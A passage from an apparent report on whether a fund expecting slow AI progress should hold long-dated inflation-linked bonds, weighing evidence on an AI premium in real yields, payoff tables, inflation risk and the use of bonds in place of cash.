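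- In early November, investors sold AI shares because they feared tighter rules and permits for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no effect on yields. This is the most relevant of the three, because such rules would slow AI down.
- On 16 November, technology shares fell and investors bought bonds for safety, but the prospect of higher central bank rates partly offset this, as Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) reported.

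None of these episodes lasted long enough to separate the effect of AI news from that of other news. Yields may also fall during a sell-off only because investors briefly seek safety, which would be little evidence of what they expect for long-run growth. The evidence fits a small AI premium better than a large one, and doesn't rule out zero.

### The sizes needed for a useful payoff

The next table shows what different AI premiums would be worth to a $100 million fund. It assumes that a 20-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bond yields 3.1%, between the 10-year and 30-year yields, and that AI accounts for some share of the 1.7-point rise in the 30-year real yield since the end of 2022. Applying ING's estimate of one-fifth to that whole rise is a guess, because ING was describing recent movements in ordinary yields.

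| Share of the rise due to AI | AI premium | Gain if the premium disappears | Bonds needed to gain $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| A fifth | 0.34 points | 7% | $146 million |
| Half | 0.85 points | 18% | $56 million |
| All | 1.7 points | 39% | $25 million |

At ING's share, the fund would have to borrow to gain even $10 million. It could save about three times as much in an AI crash by replacing an ordinary index fund with shares outside AI. Borrowing would also expose it to a large loss, since $146 million of these bonds would lose about $26 million if real yields rose by another percentage point for any reason.

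The two-world rule gives an equally large position even when AI is the only thing that moves yields. In the earlier example, the bond gains 12% in the slow-progress world and loses 48% in the fast one. A fund with R at 1/3 and γ at 1 should hold 129% of its money in the bond, which leaves it with $115 million in the slow-progress world and $38 million in the fast one. Shorting the AI asset from the two-world example with 31% of its money would give the same result. At R = 1/2, the bond holding would be 93%.

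Yields could fall by more than the AI premium if an AI slump caused a recession and central banks cut interest rates sharply. The 30-year real yield was below zero as recently as March 2022. At a yield of 0%, the 20-year bond would be worth 84% more than it is at 3.1%. A fund should count only part of that gain, because it depends on a recession as well as slow AI progress, and because the recession would also hurt the government's finances.

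It could also take years for yields to turn. In a note that Robertson quoted in August, Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights wrote that he expected real yields to keep rising until they stopped the borrowing that was pushing them up. If he is right, high yields might eventually end the AI building boom, but until then, holders of long bonds would lose money.

Unlike puts, long bonds cost little to hold while the fund waits. In December 2026 the 30-year inflation-linked bond yielded half a percentage point more than the two-year one. The fund also doesn't need to find shares to borrow, as it would for a short sale, and it has no financial interest in the failure of a particular AI company.

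### Inflation-linked or ordinary bonds

An ordinary bond's yield includes compensation for expected inflation, now about 2.1% a year on the 10-year bond, so holding one is also a bet on inflation. If expected inflation rose by one percentage point and real yields stayed the same, a 20-year ordinary zero-coupon bond would lose about 17%, while an inflation-linked one would lose almost nothing.

It isn't clear which way slow AI progress would move inflation. AI that makes workers more productive should lower prices in the long run, so without it inflation might be higher. A slump in data centre construction would lower inflation for a while. Andrews and Farboodi found that inflation expectations fell around disappointing AI releases, especially expectations for the next few years, which would have helped ordinary bonds. But long-term expectations also fell around impressive releases, which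 would have helped ordinary bonds when progress looked fast rather than slow.

Inflation-linked bonds are therefore the better choice for a tilt toward slow progress. They follow the real interest rate, the subject of the theory, and they protect a fund whose salaries and other costs will rise with prices. Ordinary bonds would do better in a recession with falling inflation, but worse if the government let inflation erode its debt, which Brooks thinks some investors already fear. In early December 2026, investors had fully priced in another increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Inflation is thus still moving ordinary bonds for reasons unconnected with AI.

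### What bonds can do for a safety fund

Long bonds are a weak slow-AI asset, mainly because nobody knows whether their returns tend to rise or fall with AI progress. Suppose k is −1, γ is 1.5, and both AI progress and the bonds have a volatility of 15%. If the correlation between bond returns and AI progress is −0.2, then by the formula for the best tilt, the fund's share in long bonds should be 13 percentage points higher than an ordinary investor's. If the correlation is +0.1, as the fall in yields around model releases might suggest, the share should be 7 points lower. Because the evidence is mixed, a fund has little reason to borrow to buy long bonds or to rely on them for most of its tilt.

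The case for long-dated bonds is better for money that the fund would otherwise keep in cash or short-term bonds. The return on cash follows short-term interest rates. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into 10-year inflation-linked zero-coupon bonds at 2.93%. If it holds them to maturity, it will have $133 million in today's money, whatever happens to AI. If it keeps the money in cash, and real short-term rates average 1% in the slow-progress world and 8% in the fast one, it will have $110 million or $216 million respectively. So if the Ramsey rule is right, a fund that holds cash is unintentionally betting on fast progress. If Maresca is right, rates stay low in both worlds, and the bonds return more than cash in both.

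A fund with R below 1 can therefore invest the proceeds from selling its AI shares in inflation-linked bonds that mature around the dates when it expects to make grants in the slow-progress world. It spends the money as each bond matures, so it doesn't need an AI premium to disappear or another investor to buy the bonds at a good price. If fast progress arrives early, the fund might have to sell the bonds at a loss to spend the money in time, so it should keep whatever it plans to spend in the next few years in short-term bonds.
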